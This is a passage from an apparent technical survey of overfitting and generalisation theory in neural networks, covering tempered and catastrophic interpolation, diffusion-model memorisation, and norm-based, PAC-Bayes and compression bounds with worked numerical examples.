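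A rough calculation shows why a classifier with a small norm uses the signal. Take n = 1,000, k = 100 and γ = 0.01, with noise vectors that are nearly perpendicular. Memorising every label through the noise requires a squared norm of about 1,000. Using the signal requires only about 500, made up of 1/γ = 100 for the signal and about 4 for each of the 100 wrong labels that must still be fitted. With 10,000 input dimensions, this second classifier gives a new input a score of about 1 in the correct direction, with a random error of about 0.2. Here an approximate preference for small norms is enough to make memorised labels harmless, in line with the earlier result for a single ReLU unit. CIFAR-10, however, has far fewer input dimensions than images.

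Regression results in the kernel regime hold in even lower dimensions. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) requires the dimension to grow only logarithmically when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) keeps the dimension fixed, a setting in which several standard kernels are known to fail.

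A two-layer network can fit noise without harm if its initial weights are chosen specially. A small fraction of the hidden units start with Gaussian weights and learn the overall pattern, which approaches ridge regression. Each of the other units responds at first only to inputs in a tiny cap on the sphere, so it can add a narrow spike that fits the noise in at most one training label without affecting predictions elsewhere.

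On a sphere in three dimensions, with 1,000 samples and caps of radius 0.00005, the spikes in the limiting kernel model add at most about 0.003 to a typical new prediction. The theorem covers networks of finite width trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but the width that suffices is polynomial in n and training time grows roughly as n³. The caps must also shrink as n grows, so the result does not extend to a network with ordinary random initial weights.

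## When fitting noise does harm in low dimensions and in diffusion models

A network can memorise noise without harm only if doing so affects its predictions for few new inputs. This is possible when the inputs have thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, and also in the specially initialised networks of Park and colleagues. But in an ordinary network with one input variable, the training inputs lie along a line, so fitting a wrong label also changes the predictions for new inputs nearby.

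### The variation norm as total change of slope

With one input, a ReLU network computes a chain of straight pieces. A hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v bends the chain at one point and changes its slope there by |u|·|v|. The same product is the unit's contribution to the variation norm. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, turned this observation into an exact formula for networks whose thresholds are adjustable and do not count towards the norm. The variation norm of f is the larger of

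∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|.

For a function with corners, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. The other term, which adds the slopes at the two ends, matters only for functions that are steep but hardly bend. For example, the line f(x) = x never bends, but its norm is 2 because it takes two units to build.

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, and five training inputs at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the noisy labels 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives slopes of 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the total change of slope is 3. Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the points like this, with suitable slopes beyond the two ends, always gives a fit with the smallest norm.

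It is often not the only one. In the example, the first line could continue past x = 1 to a peak of 1.5 at x = 1.5, then descend in a single line through the points at 2 and 3. The slope changes by 2 at the peak and by 1 at x = 3, for the same total of 3. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points with very weak weight decay, both reached the smallest possible norm, 4.35, but learned different functions.

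Fitting noise on a line requires a function whose slope changes a lot. For 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, with a true function of zero and noise of standard deviation 1, joining the points takes a total change of slope of about 19,000. For 100 perpendicular inputs with random labels of 1 and −1, the variation norm was only about 14. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) used the Radon transform (the integrals of a function over all hyperplanes) to derive a counterpart of the formula for d-dimensional inputs, which involves derivatives of order d + 1.

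### Three outcomes as the data grow

Joining the points does bounded harm. Between two neighbours the prediction lies between their labels, so its error stays about as large as the noise however many points there are. Mallinar gave this outcome a name, tempered overfitting, as part of a classification by the limit of the average test error as n grows:

| Overfitting | Regression | Classification with K classes |
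|---|---|---|
| Benign | Lowest possible error | Lowest possible error |
| Tempered | A finite value above the lowest | Between the lowest and guessing |
| Catastrophic | Infinity | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing |

Lavie and colleagues use the same three categories in their 2026 review and place the peak of double descent in the catastrophic one.

Mallinar calculated the size of the tempered harm for kernel regression without a penalty. If the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel is i^(−α), with α above 1, the test error tends to ασ², which exceeds the unavoidable noise variance σ² by (α − 1)σ². For the kernels of wide ReLU networks, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. The excess is then σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. Mallinar treated the kernel's features as Gaussian, and simulations with several values of α agreed with the calculation.

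The Gaussian kernel, which favours extremely smooth functions, overfits catastrophically. A very smooth function that passes through a wrong label cannot return quickly to the true function, so a stronger preference for smoothness makes interpolation worse. The same kernel fits benignly with any fixed ridge penalty above zero.

Deep networks followed the tempered pattern in Mallinar's experiments. For Wide ResNets trained to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 with some training labels flipped, the error on clean test images levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In the classification experiments generally, the limiting error was close to the share of flipped labels, so flipping 10% of them led to mistakes on roughly 10% of clean images. Copying the label of the nearest training image has the same error rate, because that label is wrong 10% of the time.

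Mallinar trained identical networks on MNIST, stopping some after one pass through the data and training the others until they interpolated it. Only those stopped early approached zero test error as the number of training samples grew. In a regression experiment, the inputs lay on a sphere in five dimensions and every label was 1 plus noise of variance 1. The test error soon came close to its lowest possible value, then rose once the training error fell below the noise variance, which a network can achieve only by fitting noise.

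### Spikes between closely spaced inputs

Networks with one-dimensional input can predict less accurately than straight lines joining neighbouring data points. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, included the thresholds in the norm and added a linear connection from input to output that the norm leaves out. A bend at x then adds √(1 + x²) times the size of its change of slope to the norm, which makes the minimum-norm fit unique. In the five-point example, one bend of size 2 at x = 1.5 adds 3.61, while two bends of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2 add 3.65 in total. The minimum-norm fit is therefore the one with the peak.

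A peak of 1.5 does little damage, and with evenly spaced inputs such spikes at most double the height of the function. Uneven spacing can make them much taller. If the inputs are 0.9, 1, 2, 2.1 and 3, with the same labels as before, the first line has a slope of 10 and the peak reaches 6. If the two short gaps shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, the peak reaches 51. Both gaps have to be short because the peak is where the two steep lines meet, and the less steep line limits its height.

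Randomly drawn inputs always include some such pairs of gaps. The chance that two given gaps are both shorter than a tenth of the typical gap is about 1 in 100, and the resulting spike is about ten times as tall as usual. Under absolute error, these spikes add only a tenth as much to the average as ordinary ones. Under squared error, each counts a hundred times as much as an ordinary spike, which offsets its rarity, so together they add as much as the ordinary ones. Gaps shorter than a hundredth of the typical gap add the same amount again, and so on. Larger training sets contain pairs of even shorter gaps, so the average squared error grows without limit, though by this rough count it grows only as log n.

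Joshi and colleagues measured error as the average p-th power of the difference between prediction and label. They proved that when p is at least 1 but below 2, the interpolating network's error is, with probability tending to 1, at most a constant times 1/(2 − p) times the true function's error. When p is 2 or more, the network's error tends to infinity. The same network is therefore tempered under absolute error (p = 1) and catastrophic under squared error (p = 2).

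The result also shows a weakness in the classification, which averages over all possible training sets. That average is infinite here, even under absolute error, because the line through the first two training points continues to the edge of the interval, and noise can make it arbitrarily steep when those points are arbitrarily close together. A typical training set causes only bounded absolute error, so the average is misleading.

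### From one input to many

In classification only the sign of the output counts, so tall spikes do no extra damage. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) studied a simple case in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, where every true label is 1 and a share η of the training labels is flipped to −1. They analysed the stationary points of the margin problem, which gradient descent on logistic loss tends towards.

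With one-dimensional inputs, overfitting is tempered at every stationary point, and at local minima the error rate on clean data is proportional to η. Around an isolated flipped label, the output must run in a straight line from −1 at that input to 1 at the next input. A new input in the first half of this gap is misclassified. More data make the gaps shorter but also more numerous, so the total misclassified length does not shrink.

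With inputs spread evenly over a sphere, overfitting becomes benign once the input dimension d is at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of samples. The theorem requires the noise rate η to be below some constant and the network's norm to be close to the smallest possible. The network can use its thresholds to output a positive constant everywhere, then make an exception for each flipped label. With 1,000 samples and 50 flipped labels, this takes a squared norm of order 50, whereas fitting the 950 correct labels one by one would take a squared norm of order 950. The thresholds are essential, since a network with two hidden units and no thresholds misclassifies at least half of all new inputs if it fits even one flipped label.

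Kornowski and colleagues studied the range between these extremes by training networks with 1,000 hidden units on 500 or 2,000 samples. As the dimension d increased relative to the sample size n, the clean error gradually fell from a level roughly proportional to the label-noise rate η towards zero. With 500 samples, much of this drop had occurred at dimensions far below n² = 250,000. But when nearly half the labels were wrong, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions they tried.

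With 500 samples, networks of 50 and 3,000 hidden units had nearly the same error curves at d = 250, 2,000 and 10,000, even though only the wider networks had more hidden units than samples. In this problem, the number of input dimensions determined how much harm the fitted noise did, and having more hidden units than samples neither caused nor cured it.

### Why smooth interpolation fails in every fixed dimension

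Adding a few input dimensions does not make smooth interpolation benign in regression. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, measure smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which combines the sizes of a function's derivatives up to order k, each measured by the average p-th power of its values. Their theorem has these main assumptions:

- The inputs come from a bounded region, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in it.
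- Labels are noisy at every input, but extreme labels are rare.
- The best possible predictor has a finite Sobolev norm.
- The order k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p.
- The learned function fits every label, and its norm is at most γ times the smallest norm that allows this.

For large enough n, the excess error is then, with high probability, at least

C·γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C does not depend on n.

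The case of three inputs with k = 2 and p = 2 illustrates the proof. Each noisy label can be fitted with a bump of radius r. Second derivatives within the bump are of order 1/r², so the integral of their squares over a volume of order r³ is of order 1/r, which is larger for narrower bumps. The typical distance between n points in three dimensions is of order n^(−1/3), so bumps of that radius can fit all the labels, and their integrals add up to order n^(4/3). This total gives an upper bound on the smallest possible norm.

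The next step is to show that a fixed share of training points are both noisy and well separated from their neighbours. Around most of these points, a function with such a limited norm cannot return to the true function over a distance much shorter than the typical spacing between neighbouring points. It is therefore wrong over a volume of order 1/n around each one. The number of such points is of order n, so the share of the region where the function is wrong does not shrink as n grows.

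The harm vanishes only if γ grows with n. Bumps with a quarter of the radius have four times the squared norm, so γ = 2, and they fill only 1/64 of the volume, which matches the theorem's exponent of −6 in this case. The theorem does not cover the variation norm for one input, which corresponds to k = 2 and p = 1, because it requires k below 1.5 there. Joshi and colleagues show lasting harm for this norm too.

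Fitting noise does harm here even when the fit is not exact. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues had earlier proved a similar theorem for p = 2 in *Mind the spikes* (2023), which applies whenever the training error is below the noise variance by a fixed percentage. It covers kernel regression with a ridge penalty too weak to prevent this, and gradient descent stopped too late. They extended the result to the kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth, so very wide networks in the kernel regime cannot overfit benignly when the dimension is fixed.

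### Spikes narrow enough to do no harm

Haas and colleagues also showed that interpolation in a fixed dimension can be benign if the function can have very steep spikes. They add a small, extremely narrow kernel to an ordinary smooth one. The narrow kernel is close to zero for almost any two different training inputs, so it adds only to each input's similarity with itself. This is the same hidden ridge penalty that low-variance directions create in linear regression.

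Away from the training inputs, the resulting function nearly matches ridge regression with the smooth kernel. At each training input, a narrow spike makes the function equal the noisy label. If 1,000 inputs lie on an interval of length 1 and each spike is a millionth wide, the spikes cover only 0.1% of the interval. Haas and colleagues proved that, with a suitable sequence of such kernels, the error falls as fast as any method can achieve, even though the function fits every label.

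For neural networks, the equivalent change is to add a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU. Haas and colleagues trained a network with this activation on two-dimensional inputs until it fitted its noisy labels, and its test error stayed low without early stopping. When they put the learned weights into an ordinary ReLU network, the spikes disappeared and the smooth part remained.

The construction still selects an exact fit of smallest norm, but it uses an unusual norm to which narrow spikes add little. All the useful predictions come from the smooth part of the fit, which behaves as if it had been fitted with a penalty. The construction proves that neither low dimension nor exact fitting by itself prevents good generalisation, though standard networks have no comparable mechanism.

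### Diffusion models

Narrow spikes do not make overfitting harmless in diffusion models, even though the training task is regression with squared loss, where overfitting can be benign in high dimensions. During training, the algorithm adds random noise at many different levels to training images, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing the noise step by step.

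Suppose, for example, that each image is a list of many independent standard normal numbers, and the added noise has variance 0.01. The best denoiser shrinks each noisy number by about 1% and has an average squared error of about 0.0099 per number. The denoiser that is best on the training set alone returns the nearest training image, so its training error is almost zero. It also returns a training image when given a noisy version of a new image, and its average squared error is then close to 2 per number, about 200 times the minimum.

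Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that no architecture avoids this conflict. A network with small training loss across all noise levels generates near copies of the training images, while one with small test loss generates samples from the true distribution. A network cannot do both from the same starting noise unless the training set closely approximates the true distribution at the resolution of the lowest noise level.

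Such a close approximation takes exponentially many images. If the images vary in 20 independent ways, halving the distance from a new image to its nearest training image requires about 2²⁰, or a million, times as many. In one form of the theorem, small training and test losses together require

n ≥ (8s√d)^(−d′/2),

where s is the lowest noise level, d the number of values in an image and d′ the intrinsic dimension of the data. With d = 100 and s = 0.0045, this gives about 27,000 samples for d′ = 20 and 750 million for d′ = 40. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels at the same noise level, the expression in brackets exceeds 1 and the bound is empty. The theorem therefore establishes exponential growth without giving a usable number for real images.

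Farghly and colleagues trained image generators of different widths to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. As width increased, the test error followed the classical U shape. The narrowest networks generated poor images, medium-width networks generated good new ones, and the widest reproduced training images.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that double descent occurs in these models, but too late to help. They gave each of n training images a fixed set of m random noise patterns and analysed networks with random incoming weights. The test loss starts to rise when the number of hidden units reaches about n, regardless of m, and peaks at about nm. In ordinary training, each image appears with about 2,000 noise patterns, so for 1,000 images the loss would start to rise near 1,000 hidden units and peak near two million.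 Beyond the peak the loss falls again, but at low noise levels it settles above its earlier minimum.

Implicit regularisation makes matters worse here. Among the networks that fit all nm examples, training selects one that also predicts fresh noise patterns well on the same images, and this network is close to the denoiser that memorises the training set. Extra width reduces the harm from fitted noise in regression, but here it brings the network closer to the memorising denoiser.

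Explicitly limiting how closely a network fits its training data makes extra width useful again. Urfin and colleagues calculate that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes both the peak and the high plateau, and that the test loss is then lowest with far more hidden units than samples. They also tested early stopping on networks with 29,000 to 240 million weights, trained on 512 to 8,192 small grey-scale photographs of faces. Large networks stopped at the best time had a lower test loss and generated better images than networks of any size trained to the end. Farghly and colleagues identify another safeguard, which is the use of one network for all noise levels. The network's output tends to change smoothly from one level to the next, which makes it harder to memorise images at the lowest levels.

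### Penalties and flat minima

A norm penalty also prevents the failure in one dimension. In the first five-point example, an exact fit has a penalty of at least 3λ. A constant prediction of 0.4, the average label, has no penalty, and half its total squared error is 0.6, so its combined error and penalty is lower than that of every exact fit once λ exceeds 0.2. With more data, a suitable balance between training error and norm does much better than a constant. Joshi and colleagues note that, with such a balance and under mild assumptions, the learned function converges to the true one, including under squared error.

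Some researchers credit large gradient steps with the same effect. Gradient descent with step size h can settle only where the curvature of the training loss is at most about 2/h, so large steps favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. With squared loss and one input variable, this prevents overfitting, because every function that fits noisy labels exactly is at a sharp minimum.

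It fails for logistic loss, as Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved. They took n evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels and constructed a network whose output has the correct sign and size g at every one of them. The curvature at this solution is at most of order

(n²g + 1)·exp(−g).

For n = 100, this expression falls from about 4.5 at g = 10 to 0.0004 at g = 20. Logistic loss is almost flat wherever a network is very confident, so a network that has memorised random labels can reach an arbitrarily flat minimum.

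The norm grows as the minimum flattens. Fitting 100 random labels on the interval from −1 to 1 in this way requires a total change of slope of about 9,700g, so doubling g doubles the norm. Weight decay penalises this growth. Qiao and Wang proved that networks with a bounded norm have a small generalisation gap however wide they are.

Flatness still helps where the network's predictions are uncertain. Qiao and Wang showed that if a solution already predicts reasonably well, low curvature forces it to be smooth between the outermost inputs with uncertain predictions. They obtained a nearly optimal error rate in that region. In their simulations, large steps led to visibly simpler functions than small steps did. However, their theorems apply to any solution with low curvature and do not show that gradient descent reaches one that predicts well.

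## Measuring norms in trained networks

Guarantees for networks of bounded norm explain good generalisation only if training produces networks with small norms. If small norms make extra width harmless, a suitable norm should not rise as a network widens, and an error bound based on it should fall as the training set grows. Measurements only partly support these expectations, and the results depend heavily on the choice of norm.

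### Wider networks move less from their starting weights

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used SGD without weight decay or dropout and repeatedly doubled the width from 8 to 32,768 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, 128 units were enough to fit every training label, but test error kept falling at much larger widths. The widest network had about 100 million weights but fewer hidden units than the 50,000 training images.

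As width increased, the norm of the hidden layer's incoming weights first fell and then rose. The rise came from the random initial weights, which training hardly changes in a wide network. The distance between the trained and initial weights fell as width increased. A unit's trained weight vector was almost perpendicular to its initial one in narrow networks and nearly aligned with it in wide networks, as in the kernel regime.

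Each hidden unit has two relevant measurements, which are how far its incoming weights moved during training and its influence, the norm of its outgoing weight vector. Both shrank faster than 1/√H as the width H grew, so the sum of the squared movements over all units fell even though there were more units.

The 2014 suggestion that training keeps the overall norm small fails for the hidden layer of a very wide network when the norm is measured from zero. The variation norm of the learned function does not necessarily rise, however, because the contributions of many nearly random units largely cancel.

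### A bound built from single hidden units

Neyshabur and colleagues used these measurements to design an error bound. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of classes, it limits the generalisation gap to

‖V‖ · (‖U − U₀‖ + ‖U₀‖₂) · R / (γ√n) + √(H/n).

Here V holds the outgoing weights, and U₀ and U hold the incoming weights before and after training. The norm ‖·‖ is Euclidean, ‖U₀‖₂ is the spectral norm (the largest factor by which U₀ can stretch an input), R is the typical input length, and γ is the margin.

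Earlier norm-based bounds rise with width for two reasons. Some measure the hidden layer's weights from zero and so include the initial weights. Others add up the units' movements instead of their squares. Suppose each of H units moves by H^(−0.6), which shrinks slightly faster than 1/√H. As H grows from 100 to 10,000, the root of the summed squares falls from 0.63 to 0.40, but the plain sum rises from 6.3 to 40. The new proof can use the root of the summed squares because it splits the network's complexity into contributions from single units, whereas the older proofs treat a layer as a single object.

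The term √(H/n) contains no norm. The proof first fixes a limit on each unit's movement and influence, but these limits are known only after training, so it has to cover a grid of possible limits. Each additional unit enlarges the grid. For 32,768 units and 50,000 images the term is about 0.81 before constants. When there are more hidden units than samples, it exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. A second theorem in the paper makes this term nearly independent of width, but its main term is larger unless all units have similar movement and influence.

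Of the bounds compared on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, only this one kept falling as the networks widened to 100 million weights. It orders networks of different widths correctly, but its values are too large to explain the error of any one of them. Such bounds have the form √(C/n), where C is the effective capacity and n is the number of training samples. The paper reports that C was much larger than n, so the bound on the error rate exceeded 1. It also proves a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that matches the main term, so a better proof for the same class of networks would not tighten the bound much.

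### Norms that grow with the training set

A useful bound should also improve with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with networks of depth five and 1,024 units per layer. They trained with SGD on one image at a time until the output for the correct label exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the training images. They used the same stopping rule for every training set so that the norms were comparable.

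| Quantity | Change with the number of samples n |
|---|---|
| Test error | falls like n^(−0.43) |
| Distance from the initial weights | rises at least like n^0.4 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | rises like n |
| Two published norm-based bounds | rise at least like n^0.68 |

With ten times as much data, test error falls by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds rise by a factor of at least 4.8. If the distance from the initial weights grew only like n^0.4, it would not make the bounds rise on its own, because they divide by √n. Most of the increase comes from the product of spectral norms, which appears in bounds for deep networks because each layer can stretch the output of the previous one.

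Fitting wrong labels forces norms to grow, but here they grew even though the labels were clean. The divergence of weights under cross-entropy does not explain the growth either, since the distance from the initial weights also grew with squared loss. Measuring from a different centre would not help, because networks trained from the same initial weights on two separate samples also ended further apart as n increased. But the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so their failure depends on the training procedure.

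### A classifier that defeats two-sided bounds

The Rademacher bounds in earlier sections are uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. Most proofs are also two-sided, meaning they limit the gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which all such bounds fail, even when the class contains only the classifiers that training typically produces.

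Each input has a signal part, equal to the label times a fixed vector of length 2/√n, and a noise part of D random numbers with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, so its weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, it gives the following scores in the direction of the correct label:

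| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise part reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier makes almost no mistakes on new inputs, yet it misclassifies every member of the reversed training set. That set is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may ignore a small share of unusual training sets, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier. The remaining sets therefore include at least one training set along with its reversed version. The classifier trained on that set has a test error close to 0 and an error of 100% on the reversed version, so the bound can't be much below 1.

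Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, more than the number of training samples, to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points because its boundary bends around each training point, but random new points almost never land in these bends.

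Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, with a simple boundary at large scale and many tiny irregularities near the training data. Their argument does not apply to a truly one-sided bound, but it does apply to existing techniques, including the PAC-Bayes bounds discussed below. They also point out that it leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

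### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound too loose to be useful might still identify the right quantity if it correctly ranks networks by how well they generalise. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested how well more than 40 measures rank networks this way. They varied seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, with three values each, which gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at the same loss each time because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted much of the ranking.

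Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A measure can score too well on τ merely by reflecting one influential setting. For example, a measure that recorded only depth, and was otherwise random, would reach τ = 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure then falls to 0.11.

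| Measure | Only width varies | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.24 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Norm of all weights | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The spectral bound ranked about 72% of pairs in the wrong order. Distance from the initial weights tended to be larger here in the networks that generalised better, whereas in the 2018 experiments on one hidden layer it fell with width. The path norm did best among the norms in the table. It multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. With one hidden layer, this is the sum of the squares of the products ‖uₕ‖·|vₕ| that make up the variation norm.

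Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can raise training error above 10%. The most successful version uses the worst-case change and allows larger weights to change more. It ranked about 76% of pairs correctly. Flatness is still not a sufficient explanation for generalisation, because Qiao and Wang's network with logistic loss memorises random labels at an arbitrarily flat minimum.

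Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) mainly object that averages can hide complete failures. For *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, they compared 24 generalisation measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each comparison changed one setting and used ten random seeds on each side, and they discarded differences too small to distinguish from chance. Each measure predicted the wrong direction for at least one change, with every seed. Norm-based measures did better than the others at predicting the effect of the learning rate. Most measures handled a change in training set size, but some norm-based bounds rose with more data in shallow, narrow networks.

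Their results are least informative about width. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons passed the filter, because widening networks that were already heavily overparametrised barely changed their test error. All 24 measures failed badly on at least one of the remaining comparisons. This counts against the measures, though width had little effect for them to predict.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm that predicts generalisation need not cause it. Rescaling a linear classifier changes its norm but not its test error. The norm needed to reach a margin of 1 is still informative, because it is small when the data are easy to separate. A norm can therefore support a valid bound for one training procedure but not for another.

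Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that even the path norm is fragile in this way. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with different optimisers and learning rates:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | stays near 0.1 and moves in both directions |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 and falls about 10,000-fold |

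The test error hardly differed between the three. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the problem, which arises partly because many modern networks contain normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals passing through them, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. Zhang and Louis proved that adjusting the learning rate and weight decay together can enlarge the weights of such a network throughout training without changing its predictions at any step.

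A good measure arguably ought to respond to the optimiser, since implicit regularisation depends on it. Zhang and Louis accept this where the learned function changes, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when test error does not. Simple rescaling does not change the variation norm, but this norm is defined only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Bounds for interpolating solutions only

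In linear regression, norm-based explanations of benign overfitting can survive the failure of uniform convergence. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies data with a few strong directions that carry the signal and a very large number of weak ones that carry none. The earlier spectrum has this form, with 10 strong directions, 100,000 weak ones whose variances sum to 10, and n = 1,000 samples.

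As calculated earlier, the minimum-norm interpolator for this spectrum has a squared norm of roughly 100σ², nearly all of it from memorised noise. A bound that holds for all predictors of that norm must also hold for one that puts its whole norm into a single strong direction. That predictor has a squared error of about 100σ² on both training and test data, and the two errors typically differ by about 4.5σ² by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues proved that the largest such gap among predictors of that norm grows without limit as n increases, so a small norm does not guarantee a small gap here.

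Nagarajan and Kolter's reversal argument also carries over. If we reverse the signs of the weak coordinates in every training input and train on the result, the new predictor reproduces the label noise with the wrong sign on the original data. Its errors there are twice the noise, so its squared training error is about 4σ². Its test error is about σ², so a two-sided bound has to allow for a difference of about 3σ².

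Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by considering only predictors that have a small norm and fit the training data exactly. Neither the predictor in the strong direction nor the one trained on reversed inputs fits the data, so the bound no longer has to cover them. Learning theory has long used this restriction for problems without label noise.

Koehler and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind for Gaussian inputs in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. With a suitable split into strong and weak directions, every exact fit of norm at most B has a squared test error of at most

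B² · T / n,

where T is the sum of the weak variances. This leaves out correction factors that vanish as the sample size and the effective rank of the weak directions grow, provided that the number of strong directions is small compared with n. In the example, 100σ² · 10/1,000 equals σ², which is the unavoidable error. Including the true coefficient vector β raises the bound to (σ + 0.1‖β‖)². The additional part disappears when T is small enough compared with n. These conditions recover those of Bartlett and colleagues for benign overfitting, and the proof uses no property of the minimum-norm solution apart from its norm.

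In the setting of Zhou and colleagues, the approach also shows that the worst exact fit with a norm α times the minimum has a limiting test error of exactly α²σ². A norm 10% above the minimum can therefore raise the error by 21%, and a norm twice the minimum can quadruple it. Extra data can compensate for a norm that is too large by a constant factor when the labels are clean, but not when they are noisy. An approximate preference for small norms therefore explains benign overfitting less well than it explains harmless width.

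This sensitivity largely explains why the result does not yet cover deep networks. The bound has to converge to σ², so even an extra factor of 2 would leave a guarantee of 2σ² with unlimited data. An earlier theorem covers much more general data, but with a factor that Zhou and colleagues put at 200,000·log³n. Koehler and colleagues obtain a leading factor of 1 from a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, which relies on Gaussian inputs. They expect a similar bound to hold for other data but describe deep networks as a remaining challenge. A deep network's features depend on the training data, and the smallest norm that would fit the labels is usually unknown, so it is hard even to tell how far the trained network's norm is above that minimum.

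### Compressibility as an alternative to norms

Norms are one way of preferring some functions to others, and Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* for a more general one. Choose a prior P before seeing the data, which gives every possible function h a probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

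The proof uses the same Hoeffding argument as the bound that counts networks. The counting bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all M candidates, while here each candidate's share is proportional to its prior probability. A function with high prior probability therefore gets a strong guarantee, however many other functions the network could have represented. The bound holds even if the prior is wrong or training doesn't use it, but a poor prior makes the bound loose.

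A natural prior halves the probability of a description for each additional bit, so the term ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits in a compressed file that stores the trained network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) uses a hypothetical network to show what better compression could achieve. The network has 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and compresses to 30 KiB without losing accuracy. The square root is about 0.26, which added to the 10% training error gives a bound of 36% on the test error, compared with an actual error of 30%. The compressed networks in that paper were about ten times as large, and the same formula would add 82 percentage points to their training error.

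PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to probability distributions over functions, and measure complexity by how far the distribution is from the prior. If small changes to a network's weights barely affect its performance, the distribution can be broad, which takes fewer bits to encode. This links compressibility to the sharpness measures that did well in the large comparison.

Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference that rules nothing out. In one example, he fits degree-15 polynomials with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. These polynomials predict at least as well as degree-2 polynomials and unpenalised degree-15 polynomials, across targets of varying complexity and training sets of varying size. Weight decay is also a soft bias, since it corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. The polynomial example shows that penalising all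 weights equally is not always best.

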